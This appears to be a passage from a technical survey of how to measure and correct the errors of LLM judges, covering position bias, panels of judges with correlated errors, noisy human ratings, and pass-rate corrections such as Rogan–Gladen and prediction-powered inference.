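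The exact size of the bias is uncertain. If a judge never declares a tie, a position bias of 0.192 means that at least 38% of its verdicts depend on the order of the answers, which is twice the 18.9% reported for Qwen. Ties or different methods of calculating the two figures might explain the gap. Even 18.9% would be a serious problem for a benchmark that always showed one model's answers first.

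Unlike many other systematic errors, position bias is easy to correct without human ratings. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels a constant preference for one position, while repeating the comparison in the same order does not.

### When 85% agreement means a kappa of 0.48

Norman and colleagues also report that judges that agreed with people about 85% of the time on MT-Bench had a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the difference to chance agreement, but the two figures appear to come from different items.

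The 85% agreement figure excludes comparisons that people called a tie. The paper describes kappa as covering all three labels (first answer, second answer and tie), with chance agreement of about one third. On that basis, 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 would correspond to about 65% agreement.

Human ties could explain the 20-point difference in agreement. If humans rated a little under a quarter of the comparisons as ties and the judge never called any of those a tie, 85% agreement on the rest would become 65% overall. About half of the gap between 85% and 0.48 would then come from including the ties and half from correcting for chance.

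RewardBench provides a check because every pair in it has a better and a worse answer, with no ties. Claude Opus 4.6 had 94.3% agreement there. With chance agreement of 50%, this gives a kappa of 0.89, close to the reported 0.88.

### What a panel of judges removes

Some developers average the scores of several different judges or take a majority vote. This removes more error than rerunning one judge does, as the following table shows.

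| Part of the error | Rerunning one judge | Averaging different judges |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat variation | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| A judge's own lasting errors on particular items | Stays | Shrinks |
| Errors on particular items that all the judges share | Stays | Stays |
| A judge's own offset | Stays | Usually shrinks, as offsets partly cancel |
| An offset that all the judges share | Stays | Stays |

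Suppose a single run's mean squared error is 5, with each of the five parts contributing 1. Unlimited reruns would reduce it to 4. Running nine judges once each would typically reduce it to 2 + 3/9, or 2.33, and no number of similar judges could bring it below 2.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, found that different judges disagreed much more than two runs of the same judge when scoring emotional-support conversations. Their measure of noise was 1.439 between different judges and 0.095 between two runs of the same judge. Li and colleagues' results also support using a panel of judges. On the 0 to 5 scale, the average of six models had an intraclass correlation of 0.853 with people's average score, compared with 0.816 for the best single model.

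But judges often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·c)

If k judges make errors with an average correlation of c, the panel is equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)c) independent votes. In one experiment, nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

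All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar tasks, the best judge beat the panel. The panel still did better than the average judge, which was right about 68% of the time, so a vote is useful to someone who doesn't know which judge is best. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. The deficit might be smaller on clearer items, although differences in difficulty explained only a small part of it.

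*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges choosing between two answers were worth only 3.51 independent judges because they shared errors. Using different model families, prompts or training runs did not eliminate these shared errors. Panels of repeated runs of one model are worth even less. For the two models in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the correlations between votes ranged from 0.66 to 0.97, so even an unlimited number of votes would be worth at most about 1.5 independent votes.

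Tiwari's small judges also shared errors. Their scores had a correlation of 0.53, but it would have been about 0.09 (0.275 × 0.340) if the scores had been related only through the human-rated quality of the answers.

Shared errors among judges can be hard to identify when the human ratings are noisy. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found that a three-judge panel's ratings of wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Noise in the human ratings could account for most of that gap, because the human averages had a reliability of only 0.31, and correcting for this would raise 0.44 to about 0.79. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the judges share a tendency to rate wordiness by length.

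Averaging several judges doesn't remove an offset they share, either. In the essay experiment, the average of all twelve judges would have been 88 points too low, further from the human scores than six of the judges were on their own.

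## Studies of the human ratings used as the standard

Human ratings contain errors, but the earlier sections assume they are correct when splitting a judge's error into offset and scatter. Random errors in the ratings lower the judge's correlation with them and add to its apparent scatter. A consistently lenient panel of raters shifts the judge's apparent offset without changing the correlation.

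### How noisy ratings affect each part of the error

The repeatability of a panel's ratings is the correlation between its average ratings and those of a second, similar panel. If the raters' errors are random and unrelated to the judge's, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √repeatability

Suppose the true quality of a set of answers has a variance of 4, and a single rater's random errors also have a variance of 4. Half the variance in that rater's scores comes from real differences between the answers, so repeatability is 0.5. A judge that correlates at 0.8 with true quality will correlate at only 0.8 × √0.5, or 0.57, with the rater's scores. Averaging the scores of three such raters raises repeatability to 0.75 and the judge's correlation to 0.69.

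The table shows Yates's split in numbers for this judge. The judge has no true offset, and its scores vary as much as true quality does.

| Standard of comparison | Correlation | Average offset | Slope | Scatter | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.44 | 1.60 |
| Three raters' average | 0.69 | 0 | 0.60 | 2.08 | 2.93 |
| One rater | 0.57 | 0 | 0.40 | 2.72 | 5.60 |
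| Three raters' average, one point too lenient | 0.69 | −1 | 0.60 | 2.08 | 3.93 |

With a single rater as the standard, the judge's scatter nearly doubles and its slope halves. In Murphy's 1988 formula, all the noise goes into the residual error, which rises from 1.44 to 5.44, while conditional bias stays at 0.16. The best linear correction is therefore the same for the first three rows, apart from chance errors in estimating it. Noisy ratings make a judge look less accurate than it is, but a developer can still use them to correct its scores.

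Even a perfect judge's correlation with human ratings cannot exceed the square root of the ratings' repeatability, a limit called the noise ceiling. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.262 between a model's estimates and people's ratings, with a ceiling of 0.737. Dividing the correlation by the ceiling gives a corrected correlation of 0.355, so noise in the ratings explains only a small part of the low correlation. The ceiling would be 0.366 with one rating per image and 0.870 with twenty.

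*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the ceiling on correlation with human ratings for datasets in which some items have more raters, or more disagreement, than others. The ceiling is the square root of the share of variance in the items' average ratings that does not come from disagreement among raters. Cumlin tested the method on four datasets by splitting each dataset's raters into two groups. The squared ceiling from one group was within 0.04 of the actual correlation between the groups.

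Cumlin then applied the method to a model that predicts how people rate the quality of recorded speech. Its correlation with people's ratings was 0.873 across all clips but only 0.392 for clips with bursts of distortion. The ceilings were 0.954 and 0.701, which gives corrected correlations of 0.92 and 0.56. Noisier ratings explain some of the drop, but the model also does worse on distorted clips.

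### How forecasters treat errors in observations

Forecasters mostly accept their observations as they are, and *Forecast verification* notes that even skewed or incomplete observations can give a good idea of which forecast is better. Random errors add the same amount, on average, to every forecast's mean squared error, so they don't favour any forecast, but a consistent error can. If a thermometer reads two degrees too high, a forecast that is always two degrees too warm will look perfect.

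Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, points out that standard scores reward forecasts for predicting the observation rather than the truth. Ferro constructed corrected scores and applied them to forecasts of tornadoes and aircraft icing, among others. For mean squared error, the correction can be as simple as subtracting the variance of the observation errors. In the example above, subtracting 4 from the 5.60 measured against one rater gives the true error of 1.60.

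Slides from a 2007 ECMWF workshop compare this approach with adding simulated observation error to the forecasts. Adding error to the forecasts attributes that error to the forecast, for example because a weather model can't represent small-scale detail at the observation site. According to the slides, the choice matters for forecasts of categories.

Forecasters also have to choose among sources of observations, and Ramon and others warn against choosing arbitrarily when checking seasonal forecasts. But while a meteorologist can test a doubtful thermometer against a better one, usually the only way to check a panel's ratings of a summary is to ask another panel.

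### One judge and two panels

Narayanan compared each judge with two human panels that had rated the same work. SummEval, a benchmark for summarising, contains 1,600 summaries that 16 systems generated from 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Narayanan had six sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 score the same summaries. The table shows Pearson correlations for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters.

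| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

This judge could look reasonably good in a study that used only the expert ratings, but would look useless if the study had used the crowd's instead. Larger models did not close the gap. From the smallest model to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.133 to 0.550, but the average correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.053.

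Noise in the ratings cannot explain why the judge correlates more strongly with the experts than with the crowd. The crowd's average ratings have a repeatability of about 0.83, so a perfect predictor of them could reach a correlation of 0.91. For coherence, correcting for noise raises the judge's correlation from 0.57 to 0.64 with the experts and from 0.030 to 0.033 with the crowd.

Narayanan next tested how much the ratings depended on the system that wrote the summary and on the article being summarized. For systems, the test divides the variance of the 16 systems' average ratings, each taken over 100 summaries, by the variance of all 1,600 ratings. A result of 1 would mean that ratings depended only on the system. Random ratings would give about 0.009, because the averages would still differ slightly by chance. In the same calculation for the 100 articles, random ratings would give 0.062.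 The table shows the range of results across the four qualities.

| Source of the ratings | Share of variance between systems | Share of variance between articles |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.32–0.45 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Experts | 0.18–0.34 | 0.05–0.23 |
| Crowd | 0.01 | 0.11–0.16 |
| Chance level | 0.009 | 0.062 |

The crowdworkers' ratings differed between systems no more than expected by chance, so they cannot be used to rank the systems, no matter how well the crowdworkers agreed with one another.

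By the study's figures, about two-thirds of the variance in the crowdworkers' average ratings is repeatable but comes from neither the system nor the article. The crowdworkers must therefore have agreed about particular summaries in a way that neither the experts nor the judge shared. The study does not explain what they were agreeing about. Narayanan found that neither summary length nor a general impression of quality could explain this agreement.

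A mistake in the data could also produce this pattern. If the published file paired the crowdworkers' ratings with the wrong summaries of the same article, the crowdworkers would still agree with one another and their ratings would still differ between articles, but any difference between systems would disappear. Narayanan checked the data by reproducing published figures for agreement within each panel, but this mistake would not change those figures. There is no direct evidence that such a mix-up occurred.

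The crowdworkers rated once, anonymously, while the experts rated a second time after seeing one another's scores. The experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. *Judge Ratings with Forced Agreement*, a note on educational testing, warns that pressure to agree makes raters conform to an "imaginary consensus". A new panel of experts working independently might therefore match the first panel less closely than the first panel's repeatability implies.

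Merging the two panels hides the problem. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used the same summaries to test open-weight judges. They estimated each summary's quality with a statistical model that removes differences in raters' severity. For the seven larger judges, the rank correlation between estimates from the judges and estimates from people was 0.41 when all eight human raters were included and 0.69 when only the experts were. Few datasets allow such a comparison. Of the 13 that Narayanan examined, only SummEval met the requirements of the full test.

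### When human raters disagree with each other

A judge can appear to agree with people more than people agree with each other. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed how this happens by sorting items by how much people agreed on them. In one of its datasets, MNLI, five people had decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet for 20 labels per item and compared its majority label with the human majority label. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

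| Items | Share of items | Agreement among people | Agreement between the judge and the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the judge seems as good as a person, but it does better than people only on the items they disagree about. The comparison favours the judge because noise in both people's labels lowers their agreement with each other, while a majority label is less noisy. The same happens in the numerical example above, where two single raters would correlate at 0.50 with each other, but the imperfect judge correlates at 0.57 with either of them.

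The second row shows perfect agreement because it includes only items on which all five people agreed, so a sixth person would probably disagree with them on some items. But the judge gave a different label on 11% of these items, and noise in the human labels probably explains little of that.

Elangovan and colleagues also tested judges on the experts' SummEval ratings. For coherence, Mistral Large 2 had a Spearman correlation of 0.56 with the experts' median rating. It never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for over 24% of the summaries. On the summaries that all three experts rated the same for coherence, G-Eval, a judge based on GPT-4, had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 but an alpha of only 0.25. Since the experts agreed on these summaries, the gap between the two figures probably comes from the judge using the scale differently rather than from noise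 in the experts' ratings.

To avoid relying on a single correct rating, Elangovan and colleagues propose grouping items by their median human rating and comparing the spread of people's ratings in each group with the spread of the judge's. They warn that this can hide large disagreements on single items, so they recommend using it alongside other measures.

Disagreement among people is also a poor predictor of which items are difficult for AI judges. Cong and colleagues measured how far each summary's ratings were from the ratings their model predicted. The rank correlation between these distances for the experts and those for the larger judges was only 0.09.

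### Items with more than one defensible rating

Raters sometimes have to choose one answer when they consider two reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this forced choice can distort the comparison between a judge and people.

Suppose 30% of people would accept only "yes" when asked if a comment is toxic, 30% would accept only "no", and 40% would accept either. If everyone in the last group chooses "no", 30% of people answer "yes". If a judge has the same mix of acceptable answers but chooses "yes" whenever both are acceptable, it answers "yes" 70% of the time. The judge would appear to have an offset of 40 percentage points, although it differs from people only in how it chooses between two acceptable answers.

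Guerdan and colleagues prove that if raters can choose only one answer, we cannot work out from their choices how many would accept both, even if nobody makes mistakes. Raters need either an option for each combination, such as "maybe" when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable, or a way to select every answer they consider reasonable.

The researchers tested five judges on online comments. Each human rater had chosen only one label, so the researchers had to assume what share of the raters who did not choose "toxic" would also have accepted that label. They measured how often each judge would make the same decision as people about whether to block a comment. The usual method, which selects a judge by its agreement with the majority label, always selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

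| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: same decision as people | Best judge: same decision as people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 61% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| 20% | 68% | 68% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| 30% | 55% | 84% (Mistral Small) |
| 40% | 42% | 100% (Mistral Small) |

At an assumed share of 30%, the usual method picks a judge that does about a third worse than the best one. But at 0%, Mistral Small matched people's decisions on only 6% of comments. The best choice of judge therefore depends on an assumption that cannot be tested with the human data.

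The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, extends the experiments to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected using raters' single choices performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using every answer that raters considered reasonable.

In simulations for the first version, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than changing the measure of agreement did. When raters had an option for every combination of answers, one rating per item was as useful as three without those options.

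### Where zero offset lies

A judge's average offset depends on the panel it is measured against. As in the essay experiment, a more generous panel would move every judge's offset by the same amount. The gaps between judges would stay the same, but a different judge could have the smallest offset.

The many-facet Rasch model, which test designers use to separate the quality of work from the severity of raters, shows why ratings alone cannot settle where zero lies. It predicts the log-odds that a rater gives a certain rating instead of the next one down:

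log-odds = level of the item − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold for the rating

Adding 1 to every item's level and every rater's severity leaves all the predictions unchanged. The ratings therefore determine how much raters differ in severity, but someone has to choose the zero point for severity.

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied this model to hate speech, using 50,070 comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, such as whether a comment was insulting or called for violence. A severe rater here is one who is less likely to call a comment hateful. With the scale fixed by the human ratings, all nine AI models were less severe than the median person, so they were more likely to call a comment hateful. A different group of people could change that result without changing how the AI models rank in severity.

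When Sachdeva and Boudol built the scale from the models' ratings instead of human ratings, the comments stayed in nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.916. To compare the two scales, the researchers had to align them at one of the ten questions. The questions about dehumanising language, violence and genocide were still further from the others on the models' scale than on the human scale, so adding a constant would not turn one scale into the other. Each model's severity also varied with the group that a comment targeted. It differed significantly from the model's overall severity in 82 of the 126 combinations of model and target group.

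Changing the panel can affect correlation less than it did with SummEval. In earlier work on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot answers, Narayanan found that demographic groups differed in their threshold for unsafe content, not in which items they flagged. Using a different group as the standard would then change every judge's offset but have little effect on its correlation. A developer who corrects a judge with one group's ratings also adopts that group's threshold. Reporting the judge's offset from each group would show users how much the choice of group matters.

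## Statistical theory of pass rates and model comparisons

When a judge marks answers pass or fail, two numbers determine how its errors affect the result: the share of good answers it passes and the share of bad answers it passes. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If a share θ of a model's answers is good, the judge's pass rate is

p = 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ

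A model that is right half the time therefore scores 60%.

| True share of good answers | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 30% | 45% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Average offset, in points | +30 | +20 | +10 | 0 | −10 |

The judge's error rates are the same for every model, but it overstates the pass rates of weak models and understates those of very strong ones. It also shrinks a true gap of 10 points between models to 6. The multiplier, 0.6, is the judge's pass rate for good answers minus its pass rate for bad ones. This is the slope in Yates's split, and statisticians call it Youden's index, or J.

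Real judges can be far more lenient than the one in this example. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 language models judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Human experts had labelled the feedback written by six of the models and found 86.5% to 95.4% of it valid, depending on the model. Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

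A judge that passed 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback would give the worst of the six models a pass rate of 93.2% and the best 95.0%, shrinking a real gap of 8.9 points to 1.9. It would be right about 91% of the time, compared with about 92.5% for a judge that passed everything. Its correlation with the human labels would be only 0.24, so in this case correlation is a better sign of the problem than accuracy.

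### Working back to the true rate

Anyone who knows the two pass rates can reverse the formula. For the first judge,

θ = (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.5

More generally, if g is the share of good answers that the judge passes and b the share of bad ones, then

θ = (p − b) / (g − b)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The correction works only if the judge passes good answers more often than bad ones. If g and b are equal, the pass rate carries no information about θ.

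In practice, a developer has to estimate g and b from an anchor set, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes it. With n answers that only the judge has scored, and an anchor set of m_g good and m_b bad answers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + θ²·g(1 − g)/m_g + (1 − θ)²·b(1 − b)/m_b] / (g − b)²

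The full method also adds a few imaginary passes and fails to each count, which makes the interval more accurate in small samples.

Suppose the first judge scores 1,000 answers from the half-right model, and the anchor set has 100 good answers and 100 bad ones. The corrected pass rate has a variance of 0.00275, so its 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. An interval based only on the raw pass rate, 57% to 63%, would be narrower but exclude the true value of 50%. Having the judge score unlimited answers would shrink the corrected rate's margin of error only from 10.3 points to 8.9, because most of the uncertainty comes from the anchor set.

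Lee and colleagues simulated this judge 10,000 times at each of 21 true rates from 0% to 100%. Their intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The raw intervals almost never did, except at a few true rates.

They also tested the method on human votes from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1-mini to estimate the win rates of six models. A tenth of the votes served as the anchor set. The correction reduced the average error for all six models, and the intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

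### Which answers people should label

The two kinds of anchor answer are not equally useful. If most of a model's answers are good, an error in g distorts the result more than an error in b. For judges with low error rates, Lee and colleagues show that the interval is shortest when

m_b / m_g ≈ (1/p − 1) × √(b / (1 − g))

Suppose the judge passes 84% of a model's answers, which corresponds to a true rate of 90%. The formula gives a ratio of bad to good answers of 0.33, or about 50 bad and 150 good in an anchor set of 200. With unlimited judge scores, the margin is 7.5 points, compared with 8.9 for an equal split. An equal split would require about 284 labels to reach the same precision.

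The paper's procedure begins with a pilot of about ten answers of each kind, because g and b are not yet known. A developer also needs a way to find good and bad answers without paying people to label many more answers than the anchor set requires.

### When human labels alone are better

A developer who has paid for 200 human labels could skip the judge and report the share of those answers that people passed. For the model that is right half the time, this gives a margin of error of 6.9 points, which is narrower than the 8.9 points from the corrected judge with unlimited scores.

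Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge does better. If a judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, its accuracy must exceed about 85%, and the true rate must not be too close to 0% or 100%. With 90% accuracy, the corrected judge does better for true rates between 17% and 83%, and with 95% accuracy, the range widens to between 6% and 94%.

None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving the model Alpaca-13B was accurate enough, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, even GPT-4.1-mini was, so whether a judge is accurate enough also depends on the task.

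### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction wastes information if people have labelled a random sample of the model's answers. It uses the labels only to learn the judge's error rates and ignores the share of labelled answers that were good. *Prediction-powered inference* uses that share. It works as follows:

1. The judge scores a large number of answers, and passes, say, 60%.
2. People label 200 other randomly chosen answers from the same model, and pass 51%.
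3. The judge scores those 200 answers too, and passes 62%. It was therefore 11 points too lenient on them.
4. Subtracting 11 points from 60% gives an estimate of 49%.

This estimate is correct on average over many samples, no matter how bad the judge is. For numerical scores, the same steps amount to subtracting the average offset in an anchor set, as Sunkavalli did with essays.

A poor judge can still make the estimate noisier than human labels alone. A refined version, PPI++, prevents this by weighting the judge's contribution:

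estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on labelled answers)

Setting λ = 1 gives the simple version, 51 + (60 − 62) = 49, and setting λ = 0 uses the human labels alone. The best λ is higher when the judge's verdicts predict the human ones well. For this judge, it is about 0.63, which gives an estimate of 49.8%.

The next table compares the methods for the half-right model, given 200 random human labels and unlimited judge scores.

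| Method | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±8.9 |
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference, simple version | ±6.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ | ±5.5 |

With very few human labels, accepting a little bias in exchange for less noise can help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true rate and the judge's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a range that is plausible given the human labels. This method's mean squared error was up to 9% lower than other methods'. When it also grouped answers by the judge's confidence, the error was up to 30% lower, with the largest gains when labels were scarcest.

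### When the anchor set differs from the test

Prediction-powered inference loses its guarantee if the labelled answers are not a random sample of the answers under test. Lee and colleagues argue that this is common, because developers often collect a labelled anchor set in advance and keep using it as the models they test change. The share of good answers may then differ between the anchor set and the answers under test, even if the judge behaves the same way on both.

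Suppose 75% of the answers in the anchor set are good, but only 50% of the tested model's answers are. The judge passes 75% of the anchor answers, so it appears to have no offset.

| Method | Estimate (true rate 50%) |
|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 60% |
| Human labels in the anchor set alone | 75% |
| Prediction-powered inference, simple version | 60% |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ | 66% |
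| Rogan–Gladen correction | 50% |

The Rogan–Gladen correction is right because it depends only on g and b, which have not changed. In the researchers' simulations of such shifts, it was the only one of five methods that remained unbiased.

This advantage depends on g and b staying the same, and they can change even when the judge and instructions do not. A strong model's errors may be subtler than a weak model's, so the judge could pass more of the strong model's bad answers. If the cause is measurable, such as answer length, a developer can correct the pass rates for long and short answers separately. Otherwise, it is safest to label a random sample of the current model's answers.

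### Comparing two models

A judge that is more lenient with one model than another can make equally good models appear to differ. Suppose models X and Y each answer correctly half the time, and the judge passes 90% of the correct answers from each. If it passes 30% of X's wrong answers but only 10% of Y's, X's pass rate is 60% and Y's is 50%. The judge's verdicts have a correlation with correctness of 0.61 on X's answers, 0.80 on Y's and 0.70 on both together, but a reader can't tell from these correlations that X's 10-point lead is false. As with win rates, scoring more answers only makes the false lead look more certain.

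A judge can rank models in exactly the wrong order. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) describes a judge that answers yes/no questions itself and marks a model wrong whenever their answers differ. Suppose several models each get right everything the judge gets right, plus some questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks each of those extra correct answers as wrong, so models with more correct answers get lower scores.

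The researchers illustrated this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using GPT-4's answers as the answer key. GPT-4 was right on 84% of the questions. When they changed some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers to right ones, the model's rank fell.

High agreement gives little protection against such errors. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge agrees with the truth on 85% of each model's answers, its offset for each model can be up to 15 points in either direction. The judge is then guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points. This is a worst case, but leading models often differ by only a few points.

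### One correction for two models

Labelling a separate anchor set for each model is expensive, so developers may want to estimate g and b once and use them for every model. The corrected difference between two models is then the difference between their pass rates, divided by J. If the judge's error rates differ between the models, this division enlarges the error. The false 10-point lead becomes 10/0.8 = 12.5 points with Y's error rates for both models, and 10/0.6 = 16.7 points with X's.

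Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested a shared correction on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test. Two judges read the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without the final answer, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the true labels. The shared correction used only Qwen's answers to the anchor set, which was a third of the questions. The table shows Gemma 3's lead in biology, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

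| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared correction | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate corrections | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ with labels for both models | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

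Gemma 3 was the better model, but the shared correction put it far behind, with intervals that left no apparent doubt. Separate corrections avoided this false certainty but were too imprecise to be useful. PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction and got the direction of the difference right, but its estimates were about three times too large.

The shared correction failed because Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Part of this difference may be justified. The judges had to decide whether the reasoning was sound and sufficient, while the answer key records only the final choice, so a judge could rightly fail a correct answer with poor reasoning.

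In mathematics, the true gap between the two models was 0.3 points, but the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. This happened even though the judges were more accurate in mathematics and the differences in J between the models could have been due to chance. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, but only as a warning sign, because a reassuring value does not make a shared correction safe.

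The problem also affects developers who compare a new version of a system with the previous one. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three judges assess code changes by 35 AI coding agents on 250 real software issues. Automated tests showed which changes worked. Li compared 20 pairs of older and newer versions under each judge, for 60 comparisons in total. In 32 comparisons, the judge's error rates differed detectably between the versions. The judges' rank correlations with the tests were between 0.71 and 0.79, but in eight comparisons the judge's verdicts indicated a clear improvement that the tests could not confirm.

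Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the comparison error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The judges also passed more failed changes from more capable agents, possibly because those failures looked more convincing. Li points out that rescoring a fixed anchor set cannot detect this. Rescoring shows whether the judge has changed, but not whether it treats the new version's work differently.

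Sharing error rates across models can still work in favourable conditions. Jain and colleagues used the pass rates that 14 judges gave to 14 models to estimate every model's true rate and every judge's error rates together. They assumed that each judge's error rates were the same for all models, which they call a strong assumption. With human labels for five models, their largest error was 1.2 points. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 points, and the best voting rule, which rejected feedback if at least four judges did, was off by up to 2.8. Guessing that each labelled model matched the average of the other five would have been off by up to 7 points, so the method did more than exploit the models' similarity. Using many judges and several labelled models may have averaged out differences that would have ruined a correction based on one judge and one labelled model.

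### Whether judges favour particular models

The clearest reason to expect unequal leniency is *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers or those of related models. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models compare one another's answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts. GLM-4-Flash gave itself a win rate of 34%, while the other judges gave it 18%. GPT-4o rated itself lower than the others did, at 26% against 42%. On a second set of 100 prompts, judges' scores for their own answers ranged from 21% below the other judges' average to 56% above it.

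One therefore cannot correct for self-preference by subtracting a fixed amount from every judge's scores. These figures also compare judges only with each other, so they do not show which judge was closer to human opinion. Fiedler's results suggest that other features of the answers can matter more than whether the judge and the answering model belong to the same family. Gemma 4 and Mistral Large each passed 75% of Gemma 3's correct biology answers, and Gemma 4 was much more lenient with Qwen's.

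A comparison with human ratings gives weaker but more direct evidence. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to complete three creative tasks with help from a GPT or Claude model. GPT-5 scored the results from 1 to 5, and three people rated a sample of 54 per task.

| Model that helped | GPT-5's mean score | Mean human rating | Average offset |
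|---|---|---|---|
| GPT family | 3.85 | 3.52 | +0.33 |
| Claude family | 3.56 | 3.40 | +0.15 |

GPT-5 was 0.18 points more generous to work from its own family, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). If the difference is real, it could fully explain why GPT-5 scored work from the GPT family significantly higher than work from the Claude family across the whole study (by 0.15 points, p = 0.006). The study's main findings do not depend on this comparison.

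Some researchers try to correct many such preferences at once. *UDA* pulls each judge towards the average of all the judges without using human labels. This raised the judges' average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81, but it cannot remove a preference that most judges share. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each preference as miscalibration on a group of answers, such as those from the judge's own model family. Its correction reduced errors even on groups the researchers had not specified, and made the judge's choices more accurate.

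### What correlation determines once the offset is gone

Human labels for a random sample of a model's answers remove the judge's offset, whatever its size. The judge is then useful only if it reduces the number of labels needed. The strongest argument for reporting its Pearson correlation with human ratings is that the correlation determines how large this reduction can be.

With unlimited judge scores, the best version of prediction-powered inference gives an estimate whose variance is (1 − r²) times that from human labels alone, where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels on that model's answers. The judge therefore reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction r², which equals its potential skill. The table shows how many labels it takes to estimate a true rate of 50% to within 5 points.

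| Correlation | Human labels needed | Each label is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (or no judge) | 384 | 1 label |
| 0.5 | 288 | 1.33 labels |
| 0.71 | 192 | 2 labels |
| 0.8 | 138 | 2.78 labels |
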